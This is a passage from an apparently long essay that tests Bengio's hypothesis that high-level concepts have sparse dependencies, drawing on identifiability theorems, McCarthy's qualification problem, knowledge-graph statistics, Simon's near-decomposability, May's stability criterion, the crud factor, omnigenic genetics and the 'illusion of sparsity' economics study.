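A penalty on links can easily fail to separate two coordinates of one object. Suppose the horizontal and vertical positions of a ball each depend on both of their previous values, and both have the same links to everything else. The learner could then use the positions along two diagonals instead, with the same number of links. In a fully dense graph, all the variables have the same links, so the penalty does nothing to separate any of them. Actions can still separate them. If there are three variables and three actions, and each action affects a different pair of variables, then any two actions have exactly one variable in common, which is enough to single it out.

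In the simplest Gaussian case, when all the conditions hold, the learner recovers the graph and the hidden variables, except for the variables' order, scale and zero point.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which a randomly initialised neural network generated 20 observed variables from ten hidden ones. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data and reconstructs it, with a penalty on links. They scored each method first on how well a linear formula could predict the true variables from the learned ones, and second on how well each learned variable matched a single true one. Most of the competing methods scored high on the first measure and low on the second, as one would expect if they had found a linear mixture. Without the penalty, the new method performed about as well as they did. With a suitable penalty, it did clearly better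 and made fewer mistakes about the graph. The scores were reported as plots, averaged over five runs.

They also generated data that violated some of the assumptions. The penalty still improved the matching in most of these tests, though by less. It did not help when the influence of the past on the present varied too little. The theorem requires enough of this variation, and they only conjecture that realistic dynamics have it.

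*Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) extended the theory to graphs that violate the condition about singling out variables. A longer version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026), also drops the restriction to particular families of distributions, such as the Gaussian. The theory now covers any graph without links inside a time step. Given the true graph, it predicts which variables may remain mixed with which others. In the ball example, it would predict that the two coordinates stay mixed but that this need not affect variables with different links. The experiments again use synthetic data.

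A theorem in *DSReg* (October 2026) uses the sparsity of dependencies to choose among the kind of rotations that the height and weight example left open. It applies to world models that learn to predict their own internal representation of what happens next, without reconstructing images. Earlier work had proved that this training recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection if they are Gaussian. Using sparsity without reconstruction is close to Bengio's original proposal that a learner should predict concepts and ignore pixels.

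### The fewest links across several distributions

When data have no time order, a learner needs a different source of information. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) assume that the learner sees several collections of data, for example from different countries. The same invertible function turns hidden variables into observations in every collection, but the mechanisms relating the hidden variables to one another differ between collections. Unlike Lachapelle and colleagues, they let hidden variables influence one another within a time step.

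Their learner fits all the collections at once and minimises the number of links in the Markov network of the hidden variables. For a smooth, positive density, $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are independent given all the others, and so have no link, exactly when

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(Z)}{\partial Z_i \, \partial Z_j} = 0$$

This equation shows why missing links help. Suppose the learner's variables $\hat{Z}_k$ and $\hat{Z}_l$ have no link in any of the collections. Rewriting the corresponding derivative in terms of the true variables gives a sum of terms that differ between collections, plus one term that doesn't. The shared term comes from the change of variables and cancels when we subtract one collection from another. If the collections differ in enough independent ways, the rest of the sum can be zero in all of them only if every term is zero. So no true variable can vary with both $\hat{Z}_k$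 and $\hat{Z}_l$ at the same data point, which means that every missing link excludes some mixtures. Without a limit on links, there are counterexamples in which the remaining mixture differs from one data point to the next, but choosing the fewest links rules them out.

The required number of collections is $2n + m + 1$, where $n$ is the number of hidden variables and $m$ is the number of links in their true Markov network. Thirty continuous variables linked in a chain require 60 + 29 + 1 = 90 collections. If every pair is linked, they require 496.

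With enough collections, the learner recovers the Markov network exactly, apart from the order of the variables. Each recovered variable may still be mixed with its "intimate neighbours", Zhang and colleagues' term for neighbours that are linked to all of its other neighbours. In the chain of 30, the 28 middle variables have no intimate neighbours, because each one's two neighbours are not linked to each other. The learner recovers each of these up to a change of scale, which may be nonlinear. The two end variables have only one neighbour each and may remain mixed with it. If every pair is linked, all the variables are intimate neighbours of one another, and the theorem allows each recovered variable to be a mixture of all 30.

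The same paper proves that if the collections differ enough, the true causal graph has any links, and no dependencies happen to cancel out, then no choice of variables makes them independent of one another in all the collections. This generalises the example of the second country, where the old $y$ was no longer independent of height.

The experiments used simulated data with four hidden variables, arranged either in a chain or in a Y shape, where two variables influence a third, which influences a fourth. The scatter plots show that each learned variable usually matched one true variable closely. In the Y shape, the method kept only the three correct causal links.

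These results are better than the theorem guarantees. In the Y shape, the two causes share an effect, so they are linked in the Markov network, like the rain and the sprinkler that can both wet the lawn. This leaves only the third variable without intimate neighbours. But the learner had extra help from a causal order fixed in advance, and it penalised links in the causal graph instead of the Markov network, because a penalty on the latter is hard to build into training. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the success came from minimising the links in the Markov network.

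Two papers strengthen the theory. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) also assumes that each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The learner can then recover the whole causal graph, including the direction of each link, and each variable can remain mixed only with certain direct causes. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) covers hidden variables that influence one another both within a time step and across steps, a case that Lachapelle and colleagues exclude. Here too, variables can remain mixed only with particular neighbours in the Markov network.

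### Simpler interactions between concepts than within them

A third approach restricts how concepts combine to produce an image. The ranks in the first example were possible because the conversion back into pixels could be arbitrarily complicated. Limiting that conversion rules them out, even if the data come from a single distribution.

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) ask why people see some parts of the world as one concept and others as separate concepts. They propose that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. A car can move without changing the structure of the street, but the front half of a car can't move without the back half. Different concepts do interact, as when a cylinder is reflected in a cube, but in simpler ways.

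Derivatives make this precise. Let $f$ be the function that produces the image. It takes groups of hidden variables as input, one group for each concept. Two groups have no interaction if no pixel depends on both. They have at most first-order interaction if

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i \, \partial z_j} = 0$$

for every $z_i$ in one group and $z_j$ in the other. They may then affect the same pixel, but only by adding their contributions. For at most second-order interaction, the third derivatives that involve both groups must be zero. This allows products, such as the intensity of a lamp times the reflectance of a surface. Interaction asymmetry holds at order $n$ if different concepts have interactions of at most order $n$, while no concept can be split into two parts for which the same is true.

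Interactions also depend on the choice of variables. If a pixel's brightness is $z_1 z_2$, the two variables interact. But with $u = z_1 + z_2$ and $v = z_1 - z_2$, the same brightness is $(u^2 - v^2)/4$, and $u$ and $v$ contribute separately. A linear change of variables could therefore split a concept that seemed indivisible. Brady and colleagues address this by requiring the asymmetry to hold for every linear change of variables inside a concept. They also need a technical condition, that the derivatives for different concepts are not redundant.

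Under these assumptions, Brady and colleagues prove for orders zero, one and two that a learner recovers the groups if its model is invertible and its own groups interact no more than the true ones do. The proof is by contradiction. If the learner spread one true concept over two of its groups, it would have to reproduce the complex interaction within the concept as an interaction between groups, which its model can't do. They expect the same strategy to work at higher orders.

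The theorem separates concepts from one another, but not the variables inside a concept. For example, the learner may find the cylinder but still represent its colour and position in an arbitrary mixture. However, the theorem does not require time series, actions or multiple distributions. It also allows concepts to be dependent or densely linked (knives and forks can often appear together, for example), as long as the data cover a suitably connected range of combinations.

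A second theorem is about unfamiliar combinations, such as a chair on a beach. If the interactions are limited in the same way for all possible inputs, the function has the form

$$f(z) = \sum_k f^k(z_{B_k}) + \text{a polynomial of degree at most } n$$

where $z_{B_k}$ is the group of variables for concept $k$. The first part handles each concept separately, and the polynomial describes the interactions. The values of a polynomial in a small region determine it everywhere, so a learner that has separated the concepts on familiar combinations will also do so on new ones.

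Brady and colleagues trained a transformer, a neural network built around attention, to compress and reconstruct synthetic images. They added one penalty for pixels that depend on several groups, which approximates the limit on interactions, and another for using more capacity than the network needed. The Sprites images contain two to four objects that barely interact, while the CLEVR6 images contain two to six objects that cast shadows and reflect one another. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs. "Match" measures how well the groups correspond to objects, and "separation" measures how close each pixel comes to depending on only one group.

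| Model | Sprites: match | Sprites: separation | CLEVR6: match | CLEVR6: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Capacity penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Built-in object slots, separate decoding | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The capacity penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the interaction penalty to it raised separation by two to four points and hardly changed the match. Alone, the interaction penalty worsened both CLEVR6 scores. Brady and colleagues found that the capacity penalty can reduce interactions as a side effect, so their explanation could still be right, but these results support it less strongly than the comparison between the first and fourth rows suggests.

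The model in the last row has an architecture designed to find objects. It decodes each object almost separately, which gives it the best separation on CLEVR6, but it fails to reproduce the reflections. The experiments covered only objects and did not test new combinations.

### Dense graphs, hidden causes and real data

Bengio's 2019 hypothesis is defined by each factor having few variables, and none of these theorems uses that property. Lachapelle and colleagues count links from one time step to the next, Zhang and colleagues count linked pairs, and Brady and colleagues limit interactions in how images are produced. If a strong two-variable factor links every pair of 30 concepts, the result satisfies Bengio's definition but is the worst case for Zhang and colleagues. So even if a world is sparse in Bengio's sense, these theorems may not show how a learner could find its concepts.

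A learner can use actions that each affect few variables to identify concepts even when the links among those concepts are dense, and the theorem of Brady and colleagues does not depend on those links. Recovering the right concepts is therefore not evidence that their dependencies are sparse.

All three main theorems also assume that the hidden variables are continuous and that, apart from noise, they can be worked out from the observations. The second assumption fails in the flu example, because even a patient with all five symptoms might not have flu. It also fails for many everyday concepts. A photograph of a closed drawer doesn't show whether there is a knife inside, and a video of two people may not show that one owes the other money. The first assumption fails for many of the concepts in Bengio's examples, such as whether a hand is holding a ball. These are yes/no variables, so arguments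 based on derivatives don't directly apply to them.

Nobody knows the true hidden variables in real data, which Zhang and colleagues give as their reason for using simulations. The evidence outside simulations is therefore about whether sparsity is useful, not whether it finds the right variables. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, a 2023 study of single cells found that models with sparse mechanisms adapted faster to interventions they had not seen before, and another study found the same for synthetic video. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes later work on climate records that requires each measurement to depend on few hidden variables. The hidden variables could still have dense dependencies among them.

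## Does the form of language support the claim?

The theorems show what a learner could do if concepts had sparse dependencies, but not that real concepts have them. Bengio's main reason for thinking that they do is language. His argument, which appears in the 2019 revision of his paper and in his later work with Goyal, runs roughly as follows:

1. A sentence contains few words, so it relates few concepts.
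2. Many sentences nevertheless allow strong predictions, as the one about the dropped ball does.
3. The facts and rules of symbolic AI and the entries in knowledge graphs have the same form.
4. Therefore, the joint distribution of the concepts that people can name has a factor graph with small, mostly strong factors.

Goyal and Bengio write that such strong predictions from so few variables "should be seen as surprising", since nobody can do the same with three or four pixels. This is the best part of the argument, because a short sentence need not be predictive. "If the cup is blue, the train will be late" is as short as the sentence about the ball, but it is useless for prediction. People have found many short sentences that do predict something, and this is evidence about the concepts in them.

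The form of language shows only that some small sets of concepts predict well, but Bengio's conclusion is about all the dependencies among concepts. To reach that conclusion, he also has to assume that whatever people leave unsaid matters little.

### What the dropped ball takes for granted

A dropped ball doesn't fall to the ground if it is tied to something, someone catches it, it is full of helium or it is on a space station. The sentence omits these conditions. Suppose there are ten such obstacles, and a dropped ball reaches the ground 99% of the time when none is present and 1% of the time otherwise. An exact description then requires a factor with twelve variables: the drop, the ball's final position and the ten obstacles.

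The short rule omits the obstacles, so its accuracy depends on how common they are. If each is independently present in one drop out of a thousand, the rule is right 98% of the time, but if each is present in one drop out of ten, it is right 35% of the time. The exact graph is equally dense in both cases, so a short rule may be reliable only because the concepts it omits rarely vary where the speaker lives, not because few concepts are involved.

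The computer scientist John McCarthy called the difficulty of listing all such conditions the qualification problem. *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of his 1980 paper on common-sense reasoning, illustrates it with an old puzzle in which six people have to cross a river in a boat with two seats. McCarthy imagines someone who proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. Told to leave out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. After hearing the solution, the person objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. However many of these possibilities the puzzle rules out, the person can think of another.

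McCarthy's solution was to keep the rule short and add one general exception, so that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner assumes that nothing prevents it if no obstacle follows from the known facts. If someone mentions a leak, the reasoner withdraws the conclusion. McCarthy acknowledged the drawback that the "something" becomes an object in its own right. In a factor graph, it would be an extra variable. The rule about the boat would have only three variables, but the extra variable would need connections to leaks, oars, sea monsters and anything else that can stop a boat.

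McCarthy also thought it was not enough to call bridges and sea monsters improbable, because people picture the normal situation before they think of these possibilities, let alone assign them probabilities. This is awkward for Bengio's formula, which assumes a list of variables from the start. Bengio's suggestion that people create new factors as they need them fits McCarthy's description better.

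### Exceptions or competing rules?

Philosophers of science face the same problem with *ceteris paribus* laws, such as "Birds can fly", which hold only "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents the problem as a dilemma, in a version it credits to Marc Lange. If the law means that all birds can fly, it is false. If it means that birds can fly unless something interferes, it seems to mean only that they can fly except when they can't, which would also be true of pigs. Similarly, the rule about the ball is either false or contains an unlimited number of hidden conditions.

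John Stuart Mill gave an answer in 1836 that suits factor graphs well. He argued that a balloon is not an exception to the law that heavy bodies fall, because heavy bodies always *tend* to fall, and a second law about the air works against the first. A factor graph can represent this because it multiplies the scores of separate rules. In the earlier example, the factor for a dropped ball gave a score of 99 if the ball landed and 1 if it didn't. We can add a factor for a tied ball that gives 1 if it lands and 9,801 if it doesn't. For a ball that is both dropped and tied, the products are 99 and 9,801, so the probability that it lands is 1%. Each rule still has only two variables, and neither needs an exception for the other.

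This works as long as the rules don't interact. But tying the ball to a string doesn't hold it up if the string has snapped, so the effect of tying it depends on the state of the string, and capturing that requires a factor with at least three variables. Critics of Mill's approach, such as John Earman and John Roberts, object that a tendency doesn't explain what happens unless we know whether it prevails over the others. Physicists have a law for adding forces, but it is less clear that other sciences have anything similar. Multiplying scores is an assumption about how rules combine.

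In 2002, Gerhard Schurz studied laws on which an increase in one quantity changes another in the same way whatever the values of all the other causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that each cause obeys such a law only if the causes do not interact, in a technical sense he defines. In moderately complex systems, causes usually do interact, so not all of them obey such laws. This counts against a world made up entirely of two-variable rules, but it leaves open whether factors need three variables or thirty.

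Another answer to the dilemma is that "birds can fly" means that birds *normally* can. Schurz argues that this implies that most birds can, because living things have mechanisms that keep them in their normal states, and if these had failed most of the time, the species would have died out. He extends the argument to the products of cultural evolution, such as governments and cars. McCarthy and others have disputed the step from "normally" to "most", and the argument does not apply to dropped balls. Still, it would explain why short rules about animals, people and institutions are often reliable even though they ignore many conditions.

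Bengio can accept that his rules are defaults, since he regards the joint distribution as a rough approximation of the world. A default that is right 98% of the time is useful, and a factor with twelve variables would take far longer to learn. But defaults can fail when the surroundings change, which is where he hopes the prior will help most. On a space station, for example, the rule about the ball fails every time. A learner that already has a concept of weightlessness can add one more rule, but one that never represented gravity, because gravity never varied, must first discover what has changed.

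### Why sentences are short

The first premise, that sentences relate few concepts, could be explained by the limits of memory rather than the structure of the world. In 2016, the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater described a "now-or-never bottleneck" in language. Memory for what one has just heard fades quickly, and new speech soon overwrites it, so a listener has to compress sounds into words and words into phrases as they arrive, or lose them. If they are right, people would have to speak in small units even if every concept depended on every other, and short sentences would not be evidence about whether concepts have sparse dependencies.

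The bottleneck does not explain why so many short sentences are reliable. Part of the explanation may be that people choose what to say. Bengio remarks that a statement without a strong effect on the probabilities is "not worth communicating". In the late bus example, someone would mention the one strong cause and leave out the 29 weak ones, even though the weak ones together could outweigh it. So people in a densely connected world might also exchange mostly short, strong rules, as long as some existed. We can't estimate how much people leave out from what they say.

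A long text can also describe dense dependencies one sentence at a time. To say that every pair of 30 concepts is linked, an author could write 435 sentences with two concepts each. Even a single short sentence can cover many variables. "The motion passes if most of the thirty members vote for it" mentions only a few concepts, but the result depends on thirty votes. The sentence is short because "most" stands for a calculation over all of them. If the number of votes in favour is added as a variable, the rule for the result needs only two variables, but that number still has to be connected to the votes. A running total could do this in small steps, with a factor for each member that links the old total, the vote and the new total.

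### Do facts come in pairs?

Knowledge graphs support the claim less than they seem to, because most of them store each fact as a relation between only two items. This format fits "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Benedict Cumberbatch played Alan Turing in *The Imitation Game*", which relates an actor, a character and a film. The second example comes from Wen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *On the Representation and Embedding of Knowledge Bases Beyond Binary Relations*, who studied Freebase, a collaborative database with about three billion facts. They found that more than a third of its entities (the people, places and things it describes) take part in relations between more than two items. Fatemi, Taslakian and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Hypergraphs*, found that 61% of Freebase's relations have more than two items.

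One way to force such facts into pairs is to link every two of their arguments and discard the original fact, but this loses information. Suppose Air Canada flies from Montreal to New York and from Montreal to Los Angeles, and another airline flies from New York to Los Angeles. The database will then contain the pairs "Air Canada and New York", "Air Canada and Los Angeles" and "New York and Los Angeles". Someone who sees only these pairs could wrongly conclude that Air Canada flies between New York and Los Angeles. Wen and colleagues showed that FB15k, a collection widely used to test models of knowledge graphs, was made this way. The other collections in the table, for which Fatemi and colleagues give the counts, keep such facts whole.

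| Collection from Freebase | Facts | Two arguments | Three | Four to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k (split into pairs) | 592,213 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| M-FB15K | 493,520 | 17% | 81% | 2% |
| JF17K | 102,648 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| FB-AUTO (cars) | 11,213 | 34% | 0% | 66% |

The last three rows contradict the impression that facts usually link only two things, but they fit Goyal and Bengio's expectation that relations won't need many more than two arguments. None of these facts has more than six. The maximum is nine in WikiPeople, a collection from outside Freebase described in *Role-Aware Modeling for N-ary Relational Knowledge Bases* (2021). These figures also depend on what people decided to record. Fatemi and colleagues removed numbers before they assembled the facts, which may have left some facts with fewer arguments. Times and places often add further arguments, and according to *A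 Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015), this was common enough that the makers of YAGO2, another database, added a time and a place to the usual format.

The other way to obtain pairs loses no information. It creates a new object for the fact itself, such as "Cumberbatch's performance", and links it separately to the actor, the character and the film, as Freebase does. The same method works for any factor. If ten yes/no concepts share a factor, we can introduce a variable with 1,024 values, one for each combination, and link it to each concept by a factor with two variables. This reduces the arity from ten to two but moves all the complexity into the new variable. A limit on arity therefore restricts little unless we also limit how complicated a variable may be.

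A more basic problem with using knowledge graphs as evidence is that the arguments of a fact are not the variables of a factor. In a joint distribution, "Paris is the capital of France" is a single yes/no variable, and a factor describes how it depends on other facts. For 30 French cities, including Paris, there are 30 statements of the form "X is the capital of France." Each statement has two arguments. But exactly one statement is true, so each depends on all the others, and the factor graph needs either one factor with 30 variables or a link between every pair.

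Computers can fill gaps in a database because the stored facts depend on one another. Fatemi and colleagues hid one argument of each test fact in M-FB15K and had a neural network rank more than 10,000 candidates for it. The network placed the right one in the top ten 88% of the time, which was possible only because the remaining facts contained information about the incomplete one. We can't tell from the number of arguments per fact how many of those other facts were needed.

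### What networks of words can show

Networks of word meanings look extremely sparse. WordNet is a database that connects word meanings through relations such as "is a kind of". Fatemi and colleagues used a version called WN18, which has 40,943 entries and 151,442 links. Each entry has 7.4 links on average, and at most 0.02% of all possible pairs are linked. In FB15k, whose 14,951 entities are mostly people, places and works, each entity has 79 links on average, but at most 0.5% of the pairs are linked.

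Mark Steyvers and Joshua Tenenbaum reported in 2005 that in WordNet, in a thesaurus and in a network of word associations, most words have few links, a few hubs have many, and a few steps connect almost any two words.

These counts measure links per concept, which Bengio's hypothesis does not limit. They would be relevant to the stronger claim that concepts have few direct links as well as small factors. But a missing link in such a network does not mean that two concepts are conditionally independent. WordNet lists "umbrella" as a kind of canopy and has no link from it to "rain", yet anyone who sees open umbrellas in the street can infer that it is probably raining. In word-association experiments, people usually give the first word that comes to mind, so the method finds the strongest associations and misses most of the weak ones. Fatemi and colleagues also point out that databases of facts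 are incomplete, so some links are missing only because nobody has entered them.

The networks do show that people can organise tens of thousands of meanings with few links for each. A theory of concepts should explain this fact about dictionaries and memory. To learn how the things that the words refer to depend on one another, one would need data on how often those things occur together.

### When is the claim true by definition?

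Goyal and Bengio claim sparsity only for joint distributions that can be "conveniently described with natural language". If "conveniently" means "in a reasonable number of short sentences", this is close to a definition. A text with a thousand sentences, each stating a rule about at most five variables, describes a graph with at most a thousand factors and an arity of at most five, regardless of what the world is like.

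Goyal and Bengio also say that much of what people know is hard to put into words. Most people can name position and velocity, for example, but couldn't explain how the two are related in everyday movements, although they catch balls without difficulty. Goyal and Bengio assign such knowledge to System 1 and require sparsity only of the part that people can communicate. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because it can't be wrong about dependencies it leaves out, but it also takes away much of its content. Position and velocity are high-level variables with names, so the relation between them belongs to the joint distribution of such variables, even if people find it hard to state.

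Selecting concepts is different from selecting sentences. If people only keep quiet about the complicated relations between the concepts they have, those relations are still there. But people also invent words, partly to make things easier to describe. Goyal and Bengio note that people make up a new word when they can't explain a change with the ones they have. In the earlier example, adding "flu" simplified the graph of the symptoms. The vocabulary is therefore biased towards concepts with simple relations, but this is no objection to Bengio, who wants learners to find such concepts. We learn something about the world from how often people have succeeded, since there might have been no such words to invent.

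An empirical test of the claim therefore has to fix the concepts first and then count dependencies that nobody was asked to state. A researcher could take the symptoms, diagnoses and habits that doctors record for other purposes, and compare a model whose factors each involve only a few variables with one that allows many-way interactions, using patients whose records were not used to fit either model. If the model with small factors predicts about as well, the claim holds for those concepts. The researcher could also ask doctors to write down their rules in ordinary sentences, and measure how much worse the predictions become when a model uses only those rules. The difference would estimate how much the doctors leave unsaid.

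## Is the world sparsely connected at the level of concepts?

People choose what to put into sentences, so the things that concepts refer to, such as temperatures, prices and diseases, give more direct evidence of whether dependencies are sparse. Arguments from physics and the study of complex systems suggest that each of these things should depend directly on few others, but large datasets often suggest that each depends directly on many.

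### Rooms, particles and ecosystems

Herbert Simon gave a classic argument that strong connections are few in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

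Simon describes the building with a table of numbers $r_{ij}$, the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference between them. The number is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. His table covers eight cubicles in three rooms, and only seven of the 28 pairs of cubicles are in the same room.

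Simon calls such a system "nearly decomposable". In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process. This fits Bengio's hypothesis, because "the temperature of the room" is both something people talk about and a variable with few links. But the weak links between rooms still matter. Without them, we would predict the first few hours well but wrongly predict that the rooms never reach the same temperature.

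Simon thought that evolution favours such systems. In his parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches with 1,000 parts. Each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance of an interruption, which makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concludes that, of all the possible complex forms, those built from stable units are the ones that have had time to evolve, though he warns against taking the figures seriously. The parable explains why complex things have parts, but it doesn't show that the parts have little effect on one another once they are together.

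He found the same pattern in organisations, where people interact more within departments than between them. In a passage reproduced in the essay *Complex systems* (2011), he notes that formal authority connects each member with one immediate superior and a few subordinates. Psych Safety's summary of his paper *The Architecture of Complexity* describes his broader picture as an "empty world" in which "most things are only weakly connected to most others".

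Physics provides a more exact argument. A system at temperature $T$ (in suitable units) is in state $S$ with probability

$$P(S) \propto e^{-H(S)/T}$$

where $H(S)$ is its energy. As in Bengio's formula, each term in the energy corresponds to one factor. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick pointed out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that the energy functions of fundamental physics are usually polynomials of degree two to four. A term of degree four contains at most four variables, so the factors have low arity. Interactions are also local, which means that things directly affect only what is next to them. For 30 variables, a general polynomial of degree four has 46,376 coefficients, but locality makes most of them zero.

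Lin and his co-authors used these facts to explain why neural networks work with so few parameters. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts their estimate that describing a network for an arbitrary yes/no function of $n$ yes/no inputs takes at least $2^n$ bits. With more than 260 inputs, the number of bits exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. Networks can succeed only because the functions people care about are a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

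However, the variables in these equations are fields and particles. An oil price in Tokyo can affect one in New York within a second. The signal passes through every metre of cable, so physical locality holds, but a description in terms of prices leaves out the cable and links the two prices directly. As in the flu example, leaving out intermediate variables can create many new links. Physics therefore supports the claim that a sparse description of the world exists at some level, but not that one exists at the level of words.

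A third argument comes from ecology. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), Robert May studied large systems with random connections. Suppose that $S$ species are in equilibrium, that any one species affects another with probability $C$, and that the strengths of these effects are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Left alone, each population returns to equilibrium at rate $d$. In the notation of Jacquet et al. (2016), small disturbances die out only if

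$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < d$$

The product $SC$ is roughly the number of species that affect a given one. With 1,000 species and $d = 1$, a system in which every species affects every other is stable only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.03. If only ten species affect each one, $\sigma$ can be ten times as large. If only stable systems last, we should not expect to find large random systems with many strong links. But a system with many weak links can meet May's condition just as well as one with a few strong links.

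It also depends on the assumption of randomness. Jacquet et al. note that complex ecosystems are common in nature, with tropical forests and coral reefs as examples. Allesina and Tang (2012) derived a different condition for predators and prey, where one species gains from the interaction and the other loses:

$$\sqrt{SC} < \frac{d/\sigma}{1 - E(|X|)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $E(|X|)$ is the average size of an effect, regardless of its sign. If the effects follow a normal distribution, each species can have about 7.6 times as many links as in May's model. If all effects are equally large, the denominator is zero and there is no limit. According to the abstract of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, predator-prey networks are also less likely to be stable when a large majority of their interactions are weak. So stability limits the number of links in some systems but not in others, depending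 on the kind of interaction.

### Everything correlates with everything

In the 1960s, the psychologists Paul Meehl and David Lykken analysed a questionnaire that 57,000 high-school students in Minnesota had answered. All 105 pairs of the 15 variables they examined had a statistically significant association, and for 96% of the pairs, the probability of so strong an association arising by chance was less than one in a million. Meehl later wrote about this as the "crud factor", arguing that in the "soft" areas of psychology everything correlates with everything else to some extent, because countless causes connect people's traits and circumstances.

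This does not refute sparse dependencies, because a sparse graph can produce the same result. Even the two ends of the earlier chain of 30 concepts have a correlation of about 0.05, and in a sample of 57,000, any correlation above about 0.02 passes the one-in-a-million test.

It is also unclear how large the crud factor is. Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens reviewed the history of the idea in 2020 and found that psychologists disagreed about what it meant, whether anyone could prove it existed and how to estimate it. They also complained that researchers found it a convenient reason to dismiss small effects they disliked. To show that Meehl's correlations come from dense direct links, researchers would at least have to measure how much of each correlation remains once the other variables are known.

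Genetics provides stronger evidence of dense causes. In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard estimated that 62% of common genetic variants are associated with height. Many of these associations exist only because people inherit neighbouring variants together, but the geneticists still thought that more than 100,000 variants probably have independent effects. These effects are causal, since people's genes are set before their height is.

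Boyle, Li and Pritchard proposed an "omnigenic" model to explain such numbers. In their model, a modest number of "core genes" influence a trait directly. But the genes active in a cell regulate one another through a highly interconnected network, so nearly any gene active in the relevant tissue slightly affects the core genes. These peripheral genes are so numerous that they account for most of the inherited differences between people in the trait. Naomi Wray, Peter Visscher and other geneticists objected in 2018 that the division into core and peripheral genes was too simple, but they did not dispute that complex traits have very many genetic causes.

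A graph that includes the activity of the core genes would have few direct links to height, but each core gene would depend on many others. Genetic variants are also not everyday concepts. Still, an ordinary concept such as height can depend on a huge number of weak causes, hardly any of which would be worth stating as a rule.

### The illusion of sparsity

Economists have come closer to testing the claim with variables that people can name. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, asked whether a few predictors are enough in six well-known datasets from economics and finance. They used a linear model, in which each predictor $x_i$ contributes separately to the outcome $y$:

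$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \cdots + \beta_k x_k + \varepsilon$$

Common methods produce sparse models even when the truth is dense. With many predictors and few observations, a model that uses all the predictors without constraint will fit the noise. The lasso, a popular method, avoids this by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. Another approach is to keep all the predictors and shrink their coefficients towards zero. Someone who considers only the first approach will find sparsity because the method imposes it.

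Giannone and colleagues therefore let the data choose between the remedies. Before they look at the data, each coefficient has the distribution

$$\beta_i \sim \begin{cases} N(0, \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise $\varepsilon$. The parameter $q$ controls how many predictors enter the model, and $\gamma$ controls how large their coefficients tend to be. All values of $q$ are equally likely at the start. If the data then favour a low $q$ and a high $\gamma$, a few strong predictors do the work. A high $q$ with a low $\gamma$ means many weak ones.

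They tested the method on simulated data with 100 possible predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. It recovered roughly the right proportion when the predictors explained a reasonable share of the outcome, but tended to overestimate sparsity when they explained only 5%. The lasso greatly overestimated sparsity when all 100 mattered.

| What they predicted | Possible predictors | Observations | Predictors favoured by the data |
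|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23%, but unclear which |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | All |
| Return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | All, but the data say little |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | An intermediate share, but unclear which |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
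| Court rulings on takings of private property | 138 | 312 | All |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. In that dataset, the square of average income entered the model 65% of the time, the next most frequent predictor about 10%, and the others much less often. Of the other five datasets, only two strongly favoured a dense model that uses every predictor. Two were in between, and the 68 annual observations of share returns barely changed the initial distribution of $q$.

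Giannone and colleagues also fitted their models to part of each dataset and predicted the rest. Except on the murder data, models with at most five or ten predictors generally predicted less well. Picking one small model usually gave even worse predictions than averaging over many. This is better evidence than the estimates of $q$, because useless predictors would not improve a model's predictions on new data.

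The results count against only part of Bengio's hypothesis. If the noise is Gaussian, the logarithm of the probability of $y$ given the predictors is a constant minus

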